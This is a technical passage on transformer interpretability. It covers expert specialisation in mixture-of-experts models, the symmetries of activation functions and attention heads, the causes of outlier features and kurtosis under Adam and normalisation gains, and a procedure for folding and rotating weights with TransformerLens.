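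Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe experts by what they do, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, instead of by subject. A language model labelled each expert from the 20 text passages on which the expert wrote most strongly to the stream. A second model used the label to tell passages that activated the expert from passages that activated others, and for most experts it scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The paper also tests 30 experts of OLMoE, a smaller model, on new prompts written to trigger them. In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the predicted word. On prompts meant for other experts, it was idle 80% of the time. That figure is evidence only when compared with the result on matching prompts, because OLMoE runs eight of 64 experts on each token, so an average expert is idle on 87.5% of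 tokens.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, dispute that experts divide the work by subject. They averaged the router weights of three models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE, over exam questions from nine fields. The sets of top experts for different fields overlapped by about 0.87 on average, where 1 means identical sets. They conclude that a small "standing committee" of experts handles most of the processing in every field. Their method may exaggerate the overlap, since by default it records the router only at the last token of each question, and questions in a shared format may end alike. It also measures how much weight an expert receives, not what the expert contributes. Wang and colleagues also find that committee members handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while other experts hold specialised knowledge. So their result is evidence against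 a division by broad subject, but not against experts having distinct roles.

Training affects how clear the experts' roles are. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) compares two kinds of router in models with 256 experts per layer. With either router, experts received more closely related words when training began with one expert per token than when it began with two. The paper attributes the specialisation to the training recipe rather than the routing mechanism.

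### Competition inside a hidden layer

Neurons can also compete within an ordinary feed-forward layer. A maxout unit computes several linear functions of its input and outputs the largest value. An analyst can reorder the functions within a unit, reorder the units, or multiply all the functions of one unit by the same positive number without changing what the network can compute, but cannot rotate the functions. In a unit with two functions, the values (1, 0) and (1, −5) both give an output of 1. After a 45-degree rotation the outputs are 0.71 and 4.24, and no later matrix can map both back to 1. Keeping only the k largest activations in a layer and setting the others to zero also rules out rotations, because it compares individual coordinates.

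The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the competition gradual:

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x).

Near zero, every softmax weight is close to 1/n, so SoLU(x) is close to x/n. SoLU(Ax) = B SoLU(x) can therefore hold for all x only if B = A. If A is a rotation, SoLU(Ax) and SoLU(x) must then have the same length. Some rotation turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 2, 2, 2), but SoLU maps the first to (3.79, 0, 0, 0), which has length 3.79, and the second to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1, so this rotation fails. Comparing the next terms of the expansion around zero rules out everything except permutations.

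GELU has the same symmetry group as SoLU, so the test gives the same result for both. They differ in how strongly they favour features that sit on a single neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, designed SoLU to encourage such features and trained language models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller, but adding a LayerNorm directly after it removed this loss in performance.

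Three of the researchers judged 60 neurons per model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron looking at text on which it fired strongly, and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. With 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU fell about halfway between the ordinary 16-layer model and the SoLU one, so some of the gain came from the normalisation.

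The LayerNorm also partly undoes SoLU's effect. SoLU shrinks (1, 1, 0, 0), a feature spread over two neurons, to (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), about a seventh of the length of its output for (4, 0, 0, 0). The LayerNorm then rescales both outputs to the same length. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this lets the model pass spread-out features through SoLU as small activations. In an informal, unblinded check of one neuron that responded to "left" and "right", weak activations were unrelated to those words much more often after the LayerNorm than before it.

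The softmax denominator cancels in LayerNorm's division, so replacing SoLU with x ⊙ exp(x) leaves the network's function unchanged. This supports their suspicion, because the replacement acts on each coordinate separately. Whether a researcher sees competition before the LayerNorm therefore depends on where they measure the activations.

Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure, because little can be inferred about a neuron's weaker activations from its strongest ones. In later work they examined the full range of activations and looked for features in learned directions instead of neurons. SwiGLU became the usual choice in language models instead of SoLU. The small groups of neurons that Arora and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B are in SwiGLU layers.

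Sparse routing may now achieve some of what SoLU was meant to. Herbst and colleagues tested how well single neurons detect 58 concepts in 12 models. Neurons inside experts did better than those in ordinary feed-forward layers, and the gap was wider in models that run a smaller share of their experts. But for each concept, Herbst and colleagues chose the best expert in the best layer, which gives mixture-of-experts models many more candidates, and tested it only on tokens that the router had sent to it. Both choices may have contributed to the size of the gap.

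### Attention heads as blocks of coordinates

Attention divides its query, key and value coordinates into heads, and each head computes its own weights over the tokens. If pₛ is the weight that head i gives to token s, the head adds

W_Oⁱ Σₛ pₛW_Vⁱxₛ

to the stream. Each weight multiplies a whole value vector by one number, so the basis of the values within a head remains arbitrary.

Mixing values from different heads cannot be undone after attention, because the heads weight the tokens differently. Suppose two heads have one value coordinate each, and head 1 attends only to token 1 and head 2 only to token 2. If the tokens' values are (1, 0) and (5, 0), the heads output (1, 0). Changing token 2's values to (0, 0) leaves that output the same. If the values are first rotated by 45 degrees, however, the output is (0.71, 3.54) before the change and (0.71, 0) after it. The output now depends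 on a value that previously had no effect, and no invertible output matrix can map both results to the same vector.

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that only two kinds of weight change preserve what standard attention computes. One can reorder the heads, and one can change the value basis and the shared query-key basis within each head, each by any invertible matrix. The theorem assumes that the weight products have full rank and that no two heads have the same query-key product. Rotary positions, normalised queries and keys, and per-coordinate gates restrict the bases within a head, but the heads can still be reordered.

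*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) checks the block structure by brute force on a layer with two heads of width four. Of the 40,320 ways to reorder the eight coordinates jointly in the queries, keys and values, 1,152 left the output unchanged. These are the reorderings that keep each head's coordinates together. Each head's coordinates can be ordered in 24 ways and the two heads can be ordered in two ways, which gives 24 × 24 × 2 = 1,152.

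Heads therefore restrict the choice of basis less than neurons do. Each unit in an ordinary hidden layer can at most be rescaled, whereas a head allows any invertible change of basis in its output space, as *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) points out. For 4,096 value coordinates in 32 heads of width 128, the permitted changes of basis have 524,288 free parameters, compared with 4,096 for the same number of ReLU neurons. When several query heads share one set of keys and values, as in many current models, they also share a value basis. Query heads can then swap places within their group, as can whole groups, but a single query head generally cannot move to another group.

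## Why trained networks align with coordinates that their architecture leaves free

The residual stream of a pre-norm transformer can be rotated without changing the network's output, as long as the weights are rotated to match. Yet in most trained pre-norm transformers, a few coordinates carry values many times larger than the rest, and they are the same coordinates for almost every input. If the axes were arbitrary, the large values should lie along directions that mix hundreds of coordinates. Since all the rotated copies of a network compute the same function, the explanation has to come from why training produces one copy rather than another.

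### Measuring alignment with kurtosis

Kurtosis measures how much of the spread in a set of values comes from a few extreme ones. For the d coordinates of one activation vector, with a mean near zero, it is

(mean of xᵢ⁴) / (mean of xᵢ²)².

A large Gaussian sample has a kurtosis of 3, and excess kurtosis subtracts that 3.

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis to detect a privileged basis. If a network represents each feature by a random direction, the coordinates of that direction look like a Gaussian sample. This is because a random direction can be drawn by taking d independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling them to length one, since a Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle. The coordinates of a sum of features also look like a Gaussian sample. For a vector with a uniformly random direction, the expected kurtosis is exactly 3d/(d + 2), or 2.995 for 1,280 coordinates.

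A single outlier can raise the kurtosis greatly. If 1,279 coordinates are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the last one is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all the coordinates, giving each a share of typical size 20/√1280 ≈ 0.56, and brings the kurtosis back to about 3.

A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the axes are unusual, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't show that they are arbitrary, because features aligned with the axes would also give 3 if their strengths were Gaussian.

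Definitions of kurtosis also differ between papers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) first computes the root mean square of each coordinate over many inputs, then compares the d results. Its kurtosis is 1 when all coordinates have the same size and d when one coordinate dominates. If every token had one huge value, in a different coordinate for each token, the per-token kurtosis would be large but this one would be close to 1. Kurtosis figures can therefore safely be compared only within a paper.

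### Rotating a model after training and during it

Tim Dettmers reported that some coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times those of any other. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. Over 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates with at least one outlier, which they defined as a value above 6 in absolute size. The kurtosis was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations.

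LayerNorm was the first suspected cause of this alignment, because it subtracts the mean and gives each coordinate its own gain. A model that instead used RMSNorm with one learned scale for the whole vector performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

The second possible cause was limited numerical precision. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping its largest features in their own coordinates. But rotating the trained weights of the single-scale model barely changed its loss, as the opening section described, so rounding errors did not tie the finished model to its original axes.

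Precision could still matter during training, when gradients vary widely in size. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, one with the same rotation for every read and write and the other with a different rotation for each. Each rotation is next to a full matrix that could absorb it, so the rotations don't change which functions the model can express. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original.

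| Model | Kurtosis in the stream's axes | Kurtosis in the layers' axes |
|---|---|---|
| No added rotations | Far above 3 | The same axes |
| One shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | Similar to the model without rotations |
| Separate rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

The outliers followed the axes in which the layers store their weights and disappeared from the axes of the residual stream. They were much weaker when each layer had its own axes, so most of the effect depends on many layers sharing a basis. Adam was the strongest remaining axis-dependent part of the system, so Elhage and colleagues suspected it but did not claim proof.

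In the 2023 experiments, the trained model kept working after its stream and weights were rotated together. The privileged basis belongs to the particular copy that training produced, and a rotated copy has a kurtosis of 3. Later writers sometimes misread these experiments as showing that a trained model cannot be rotated. Guda, for example, writes that such a rotation should preserve the function but that trained models don't work that way, and cites the 2023 results. This mistake doesn't affect Guda's own findings, because they describe the stream relative to the predicted token's unembedding vector, which rotates with the model.

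### Changing only the optimiser

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained the same GPT-2 models with and without Adam. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam and about 3 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves every weight in proportion to its gradient. It was 70 with RMSProp, which rescales each weight's step as Adam does but has no momentum.

The SGD model also predicted text worst, so it might have lacked outliers only because it had learned less. A smaller comparison rules this out. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories, SGD with momentum takes about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss. Excess kurtosis still stays near 0 throughout training with SGD, while it climbs above 100 with Adam.

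Kaul and colleagues then kept Adam but ran it in a different basis. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, multiplies each gradient by a fixed orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's step from the result and transforms that step back to the original basis. They combined it with a softmax that has an extra 1 in its denominator, so that an attention head can give little weight to every token. Together the two changes lowered the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without hurting the model. The softmax change alone stopped heads from concentrating on the first token but left the outliers in place.

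OrthoAdam is closely related to the separate rotations of Elhage and colleagues, who got the same result by changing the network instead of the optimizer. If a network uses W = QW′ and Adam trains W′, the gradient for W′ is QᵀG, where G is the gradient for W. Adam's step on W′ therefore changes W by Q times the step that Adam computes from QᵀG, which amounts to running Adam on W in rotated axes.

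### Why Adam depends on the axes

Rotating a model also rotates its gradients. If a writer W becomes QW and the rest of the model changes to match, the loss is the same and the gradient G becomes QG. A step of gradient descent gives

QW − ηQG = Q(W − ηG),

where η is the learning rate. The rotated model's new weights are the rotated version of the original model's new weights, and this holds again at every later step. Momentum makes no difference, because it only adds up past gradients.

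*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves the same for Muon and Shampoo, two optimisers that do rescale gradients. Muon takes the singular value decomposition of its averaged gradient matrix, UΣVᵀ, and uses UVᵀ as the step. A rotation Q turns U into QU, so the step becomes QUVᵀ. In practice Muon approximates UVᵀ by repeatedly computing products such as XXᵀX, which also rotate with X.

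Adam divides each entry of the averaged gradient by the square root of a running average of that entry's squares. On the first step, this leaves little more than the sign of each entry. If two weights have the gradient (2, 1), Adam moves both by the same amount, in the direction −(1, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (0.71, 2.12). Adam again moves along −(1, 1), but in the new axes. In the original axes, this direction is −(1.41, 0), so the second weight does not move. Gradient descent would have moved along −(2, 1) in both cases.

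Adam takes equivalent steps when the coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped, because squaring the gradient entries removes their signs and Adam treats every position alike. These signed permutations are the only orthogonal changes of basis for which this holds in general. Li and colleagues prove a matching result for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a product of two thin matrices. The basis between the two matrices is arbitrary, and SGD takes equivalent steps under any rotation of it, but Adam does so only under signed permutations.

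Adam also adds a small constant ε to the denominator, usually only to prevent division by zero. If ε is much larger than the gradients, all the denominators are nearly equal and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. Consistent with this, He and colleagues reduced outliers by raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵. In a model with seven billion parameters, the change also slowed training considerably.

These symmetries let us predict the expected kurtosis of a token's vector exactly. Suppose the architecture allows every rotation of the stream, the optimiser respects rotations, and the initial weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance within each matrix. A rotated set of initial weights is then exactly as likely as the original set, and training from it produces the same model, rotated. All rotated copies of the trained model are therefore equally likely, so the expected kurtosis is 3d/(d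 + 2), just below 3. This still holds with weight decay, because a rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged.

If any of the three conditions fails, the argument no longer rules out outliers, but it doesn't predict whether they will appear or how large they will be.

Adam's dependence on the axes also affects which function a model learns. Singh trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. Both models in a pair started with the same function, but Singh rotated the shared query-key basis of each attention head in one of them. With SGD, the two models stayed equivalent up to rounding error. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as two models whose initial weights differed by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices, which determine the attention scores and don't depend on the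 basis, differed by 56%.

The same dependence appears when the data are rotated instead of the weights. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) studies classification problems in which Adam finds a nearly optimal curved boundary. Small rotations of the data can make Adam find a straight boundary that is worse than the one gradient descent finds.

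### Why a gain that folds still matters in training

A normalisation gain γ folds into the reader W that follows it, so the finished network only needs the product W_eff = W diag(γ). During training, however, the optimiser updates W and γ separately. Let G now be the gradient of the loss with respect to W_eff. By the chain rule, the gradient for W is G diag(γ), and the gradient for γⱼ is the sum of WᵢⱼGᵢⱼ over all rows i, which is entry j on the diagonal of WᵀG. After one small step of gradient descent, W_eff has changed by approximately

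−η[G diag(γ²) + W diag(diag(WᵀG))],

where the inner "diag" takes the diagonal of a matrix and the outer one puts it back into a diagonal matrix. The approximation leaves out a term of size η². A folded network would have changed by −ηG.

The first term makes column j learn at a rate proportional to γⱼ². The second moves each column along its own current direction. For example, let W = (1, 1), γ = (2, 0.5) and G = (1, 1). The folded network changes both weights by −η. With a separate gain, the weights change by about −η(4 + 1) = −5η and −η(0.25 + 1) = −1.25η. For η = 0.01, these approximations give −0.05 and −0.0125, and the exact changes are −0.0498 and −0.01245.

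The second term depends on the axes even when every gain is 1, as at the start of training, because taking the diagonal of a matrix does not commute with rotation. Separate gains therefore break the rotational symmetry of training from the first update, even with plain gradient descent. When several readers share a gain, its gradient is the sum of their contributions, so the coordinate grows or shrinks for all of them together.

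A single scale s for the whole vector has no such effect. With W_eff = sW, the change is

−η[s²G + tr(WᵀG)W],

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A rotation leaves that sum unchanged, so training still treats all the axes alike.

Adam largely removes the factor γⱼ from the gradient of W, so column j of the effective matrix moves roughly in proportion to γⱼ instead of γⱼ². But Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes even without gains.

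### Whether gains cause the outliers

Published experiments seem to disagree about whether gains cause outliers. He and colleagues trained transformers of about 130 million parameters with LayerNorm, RMSNorm and an RMSNorm without learned parameters. Outliers appeared in every pre-norm model, with a peak kurtosis more than 10,000 times its initial value, and the model without any gain had the highest kurtosis. Outliers also appeared when the normalisation came after the addition. The single-scale models of Elhage and colleagues and of Kaul and colleagues had outliers too. These results suggest that gains do not cause the outliers.

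Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing the optimiser, the normalisation and how the embeddings were handled. When a model is trained with Muon, its embeddings are usually still trained with Adam, because this converges better and saves computation. Some of their models therefore have an extra full matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding, which Park and colleagues call an embedding projection.

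| Optimiser for most matrices | Optimiser for embeddings | Scale in RMSNorm | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | One per coordinate | No | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | One per coordinate | No | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Muon | One per coordinate | No | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | One per coordinate | Yes | 703.23 |
| Muon | Adam | Single | No | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | Single | Yes | 0.04 |

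Replacing Adam with Muon for most of the weights hardly helped. Also switching to a single scale lowered the kurtosis from 1,575 to 67, a much larger drop than the embedding projection gave on its own. Only the model with all three changes had a kurtosis near zero.

The symmetry argument explains most of this. In the last row, the normalisation has no separate gains, and every matrix next to the stream is trained by an optimiser whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes. Adam still trains the embeddings, but the projection lies between them and the stream. Rotating the stream changes the projection but not the embeddings, so Adam's dependence on the axes doesn't reach the stream. In every other row, Adam trains weights next to the stream, the normalisation has separate gains, or both. The experiments with Adam but no gains, and those with gains but little Adam, show that either ingredient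 is enough to produce outliers, so removing only one can make it look irrelevant.

After training, the projection folds into the embeddings and the unembedding, so it doesn't add to what the model can compute. Like a foldable gain, it affects only which weights training produces.

The result also held in a longer run, when Park and colleagues trained the full version on one trillion tokens and its kurtosis stayed near zero. With weights and activations rounded to four bits, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained the same way with Adam. Training with Muon processed tokens at 97.9% of the speed of training with Adam, so training can be fast without producing outliers.

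Other results fit less well. He et al. tested SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in axes computed from the gradients. Those axes turn with the weights, so SOAP should be equivariant to rotations, at least in exact arithmetic. In a 125-million-parameter model with ordinary LayerNorm, SOAP lowered their measure of kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. Park et al.'s models with Muon and separate gains, however, kept very large outliers. The two experiments differ in model size, optimiser and definition of kurtosis, and the symmetry argument does not determine how strongly gains should act in either.

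*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared six optimisers on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, measuring outliers by the ratio of the largest value in a vector to the median. Muon gave the lowest ratios and Shampoo the highest, although both are rotation-equivariant. The models follow the design of OLMo 2, whose gains on normalised outputs cannot be folded into the weights, so the architecture has preferred axes and the prediction of a Gaussian kurtosis doesn't apply. But this doesn't explain the gap between Muon and Shampoo, so the size of outliers evidently depends on more than symmetry. For every optimiser, a higher learning rate gave larger outliers, as He and colleagues found for AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay.

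Vlassis et al. also found that outliers did not predict how well a model keeps its accuracy after rounding to four bits. Among models with 760 million parameters and equal loss, accuracy after rounding was 59.3% for those trained with Shampoo and 50.0% for those trained with Muon. He et al., by contrast, found that kurtosis closely tracked the damage from eight-bit rounding.

### Whether the large values do something useful

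Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers have a function and are not just an artefact of the optimiser that should be safe to remove. RMSNorm, unlike Dynamic Tanh, lets one very large coordinate shrink all the others, and the function depends on this. Suppose a stream has 1,280 coordinates, one equal to 100 and the rest with a root mean square of 1. The divisor is then 2.97, and the others shrink to about a third of their size. If the large coordinate grows to 200, they shrink to less than a fifth. A layer can therefore control the size of all the others by writing to one coordinate, which Qiu and colleagues call outlier-driven rescaling.

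The gain of 0.004 that they found on coordinate 304 supports their explanation. In the example, the value of 100 would leave the normalisation as 34, and such a gain would reduce it to 0.13. The layers that read the result hardly receive the outlier itself, only its effect on the other coordinates. The large values also depend little on the input. In Qwen3-Next, coordinate 1572 is larger than all others across tokens.

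Qiu and colleagues tested the idea by clipping the stream during training, so that no coordinate could exceed a set size. In a two-billion-parameter model, a limit of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006, and a limit of 100 or less made training diverge. In models with gated attention, a limit of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. The instability therefore came mostly from disturbing attention, where outliers help a head put its weight on an unimportant token. The outliers that persist across tokens mattered less.

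This account explains why a large component in the stream is useful, but not why it lies along a single coordinate. The divisor depends only on the vector's length, so a large component in any direction would shrink the rest equally well. Clipping doesn't settle this question, because a limit of 10 per coordinate still allows a vector of length 10√d, spread evenly across coordinates. Something else has to select an axis, and Adam and per-coordinate gains can both do so. Gains also make a single coordinate more practical, because one small γⱼ suppresses coordinate j for every weight matrix that takes the normalised vector as input, whereas each matrix would have to learn separately to ignore a mixed direction.

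An identity that He and colleagues derive separates the size of a component from its alignment. Take n token vectors, scaled so that their entries have a mean square of 1. Then

Σ_{α,β} (x_αᵀx_β)² = n²dK + Σ_{i≠j} cᵢⱼ².

The left side sums over all pairs of tokens, K is the paper's version of kurtosis, and cᵢⱼ is the product of coordinates i and j summed over the tokens. A rotation leaves the left side unchanged, so it can only shift the total on the right between kurtosis and correlations among coordinates. If every token has the vector (√d, 0, …, 0), then K = d and the correlations are zero. If a rotation turns this vector into (1, 1, …, 1), then K falls to 1 and the correlations increase to keep the total the same.

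When tokens share a large component, their vectors point in similar directions and the left side is large. He and colleagues observed this in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The layer whose kurtosis rose above 1,000 was also where different inputs were most alike, with an average similarity above 0.8, and kurtosis and similarity peaked at about the same time. They also report that this link depends on whether the optimiser adjusts each weight separately, which we would expect if the optimiser determines which term on the right grows.

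The combination also explains why Adam alone doesn't always produce extreme outliers. He et al. removed the usual normalisations from the block and kept training stable by scaling down layer outputs and limiting attention scores. In seven-billion-parameter models trained with AdamW, peak kurtosis stayed below 10, compared with an average above 600 in the pre-norm model, at about the same loss. Without a division in front of each layer, a large coordinate can't rescale the layer's input. GatedNorm also reduces outliers, even though Adam still trains the weights.

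The model that Park and colleagues trained without outliers is harder to fit into this account. It keeps the division and has no gates. After 100 billion tokens, it scored 41.4 on the benchmarks before rounding, against 41.5 for the Adam model. Either it needs little rescaling, or it rescales with a large component spread over many coordinates. Kurtosis cannot distinguish these cases, because both give a value near 3, but measuring how much of the stream's length lies along its largest principal component would distinguish them. Qiu and colleagues leave open why rescaling helps training.

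## What an analyst can fold away, and what folding changes

Folding and rotating a network leave its function unchanged, but they can hide what training did to its coordinates and change many of the numbers analysts measure. Either step is easy to get wrong, so an analyst should compare the model's outputs before and after each one.

### A procedure with two checks

1. Run the original model on varied text and save the log-probabilities it gives to the next token.
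2. List every operation that acts on coordinates, in the order in which the model applies them.
3. For each one, look for a linear map directly before or after it. Note every other operation that takes the same vector and every other layer that uses the same matrix.
4. Fold the operations that have such a map.
5. Run the folded model on the same text and compare.
6. Draw a random orthogonal matrix Q, for example from the QR decomposition of a matrix of Gaussian numbers. Rotate the embeddings, writers, writer biases and readers with it, as in the computational invariance theorem.
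7. Compare the outputs again.

The order within step 4 matters. The following one works for a pre-norm transformer.

1. If two parts of the model share a matrix, give each its own copy.
2. Fold LayerScale and similar scales into the writers.
3. Fold each normalisation bias β into the readers' biases, then each gain γ into the readers' weights.
4. If the model uses LayerNorm, subtract the mean from the embeddings, the writers' outputs and the writers' biases, and delete the mean subtraction.
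5. Move the value biases into the attention output bias.

The analyst folds the bias before the gain because Wβ uses the reader's original weights, W. With W = (1, 1), γ = (2, 0.5) and β = (1, 0), the reader's bias should grow by 1, but using the folded weights (2, 0.5) would give 2. The analyst also folds LayerScale before the mean subtraction because scaling a zero-mean vector can give it a nonzero mean. If a writer outputs (2, 4) and the scales are (1, 0.5), the layer adds (2, 2), and subtracting the mean leaves (0, 0). Subtracting the mean first gives (−1, 1), and scaling then gives (−1, 0.5).

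### What a failed comparison reveals

Folded weights never give exactly the same numbers, because computers round. *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, a guide from TransformerLens, a software library for recording and altering the activations of language models, explains how to tell rounding from mistakes when comparing the library's copy of a model with the original. With 32-bit numbers and a plain implementation of attention, the largest difference in the scores is typically below 0.00005, and a difference of 0.0001 or more is suspicious. With the 16-bit format bfloat16, differences of up to 0.01 are normal. In doubtful cases, the guide recommends running both versions with 64-bit numbers, which shrinks rounding error by about eight orders of magnitude but leaves a mistake the same size.

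An analyst who has rebuilt the model in other software should compare it with the original before folding anything, because a difference at this stage comes from the rebuilding. For example, some models store each gain as its difference from 1, so the rebuilt model must scale by 1 + γᵢ, which is also the number to fold. If the difference appears only after folding, the analyst can switch off one folding step at a time to find the faulty one. The cause is usually a matrix that takes the scaled values as input but was left out of the fold, a matrix that another layer also uses, or a nonlinear operation between the scale and the matrix.

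TransformerLens recommends starting tests with a single token, which makes errors easier to locate. But a one-token test can't detect mistakes in the queries and keys, because every attention weight is 1 regardless of the scores. Testing a mixture-of-experts model requires enough text to activate every expert.

If the folded model passes and the rotated one fails, either some operation on the residual stream still depends on its axes or the analyst did not rotate one of the matrices. Two simpler changes of basis, reordering the coordinates and flipping the signs of some of them, help to distinguish these two cases.

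| Cause of the failure | Reordering | Sign flips | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A matrix left out of the rewriting | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Unequal gains still in place | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Mean subtraction still in place | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Tanh applied to the stream | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The second row includes gains that cannot be folded, such as those on normalised layer outputs in Gemma 2. If a random rotation passes the test, the stream's axes almost certainly have no special role in the function the network computes, though the trained activations may still line up with them.

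### What TransformerLens folds

TransformerLens implements the standard steps in its `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module. It folds normalisation gains and biases into the weights that read from the residual stream, creating biases where a model has none, as in the attention layers of GPT-Neo. It removes the mean from everything that writes to the stream, including position embeddings, and moves the value biases into the output bias. It also subtracts the average unembedding vector from every token's unembedding vector, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

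For LayerNorm models, the library also subtracts the mean of each folded reader's weights from those weights. This doesn't change the reader's output, because the normalized input has zero mean and therefore no component along the all-ones direction. The gain must be folded in first. For example, with γ = (2, 0.5), the reader (1, 1) folds to (2, 0.5), and subtracting the mean gives (0.75, −0.75). Both give 1.5 for the input (1, −1). Subtracting the mean before folding would have reduced the reader to (0, 0).

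An optional step chooses a new basis inside each attention head. It takes the singular value decomposition of the product of the value and output matrices, then splits the factors between the two matrices so that the output matrix preserves lengths. A head's internal vector then has the same length as the vector the head adds to the residual stream. The step makes a similar change for queries and keys, which is valid only if the model has neither rotary position embeddings nor query and key normalisation.

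Until recently, the library's standard loading function applied the main steps by default. Larson's *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) explains that the recommended way of loading a model in version 3.0 keeps the original weights unless the user requests processing. The same analysis can therefore record different activations before and after this change. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends processed weights for attributing scores to components and measuring the length of the stream, and original weights for reproducing a model's raw scores. It also warns against running the processing twice. Subtracting a mean twice is harmless in exact arithmetic, but folding a gain of 2 twice would multiply the weights by 4 unless the first fold had reset the gain to 1.

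After folding, LayerNorm still subtracts the mean before dividing, according to a comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* (2026). The subtraction changes nothing in the original axes, because the stream's mean is already zero. But rotating the stream generally makes its mean nonzero, so a processed GPT-2 fails the rotation check until the analyst removes the subtraction.

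### Models that need exceptions

GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them. Folding the final gain into it would also rescale the embeddings, so the analyst has to copy the matrix first. The folded model doesn't fit the original file format, which stores a single matrix and no unembedding bias.

RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so removing means from the weights that read from and write to the residual stream would change what an RMSNorm model computes. Removing the average unembedding vector doesn't change the output probabilities with either normalisation, unless the model caps its scores, as Gemma 2 does with a scaled tanh. With a cap of 30, scores of 10 and 20 become 9.6 and 17.5, a gap of 7.8. Subtracting 15 from both scores before the cap widens the gap to 9.9, so the probabilities change.

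Models that normalise layer outputs, such as OLMo 2, have gains with no matrix to fold into. TransformerLens also records the input to their layers at a different point in the block, so an analyst should check where an activation was recorded before comparing it with one from a pre-norm model.

In mixture-of-experts models, the gain can be folded into the router and the experts together. The older TransformerLens loading code, shown in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, skips this step and warns that it is impossible, but that is a limitation of the software.

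Rounding errors are a more serious problem in mixture-of-experts models, because they can change which experts run. On Mixtral in half precision, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a standard deviation of about 0.002 in the absolute error of the scores, and recommends either leaving the weights unprocessed or using a more precise format. Any model in bfloat16 has a milder version of this problem, since rounding can change a folded weight by up to 0.4%. Weights stored in four bits generally no longer match their allowed values after folding. One remedy is to compute in a more precise format and round only once, at the end. A compression tool from vLLM, a project that makes software for running language models, does this when it removes the mean from embeddings.

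### Every operation in one table

The fourth column lists the changes of basis that each operation allows for the vector it acts on, after any folding. When several operations act on the same vector, only the changes common to all of them are allowed.

| Operation | Position | Does it fold? | Changes of basis that survive | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation gain and bias | Just before readers | Yes, into the readers | All invertible matrices | Fold into every reader, bias first |
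| LayerNorm's mean subtraction | Before the division | Yes, into the writers | All invertible matrices | Remove the mean from all writers and embeddings |
| Division in RMSNorm or LayerNorm | Before readers | No | Rotations, reflections and overall rescaling | Keep it, freeze it or fine-tune it away |
| BatchNorm after training | Beside a linear map | Yes | All invertible matrices | Fold |
| LayerScale, ReZero | After a writer | Yes, into the writer | All invertible matrices | Fold before removing means or rotating |
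| Value bias | Inside an ungated attention head | Yes, into the output bias | All invertible matrices within the head | Fold |
| PreAffine, or a scale on the skip path | Before a division | No | Mixing only where scales keep a fixed ratio at every normalisation | Keep the stream's axes |
| Gain on a normalised output | Between the division and the stream | No | Mixing only where gains are equal in size in every layer | Keep the stream's axes |
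| Gain on normalised queries and keys | Before the attention score | No | Usually only sign flips | Keep the head's axes; rotate the stream freely |
| ReLU or GELU | Hidden layer | No | Permutations; for ReLU also positive scalings | Study single neurons |
| SwiGLU | Hidden layer | No | Permutations; non-zero scalings of W_up's output | Study neurons together with their output weights |
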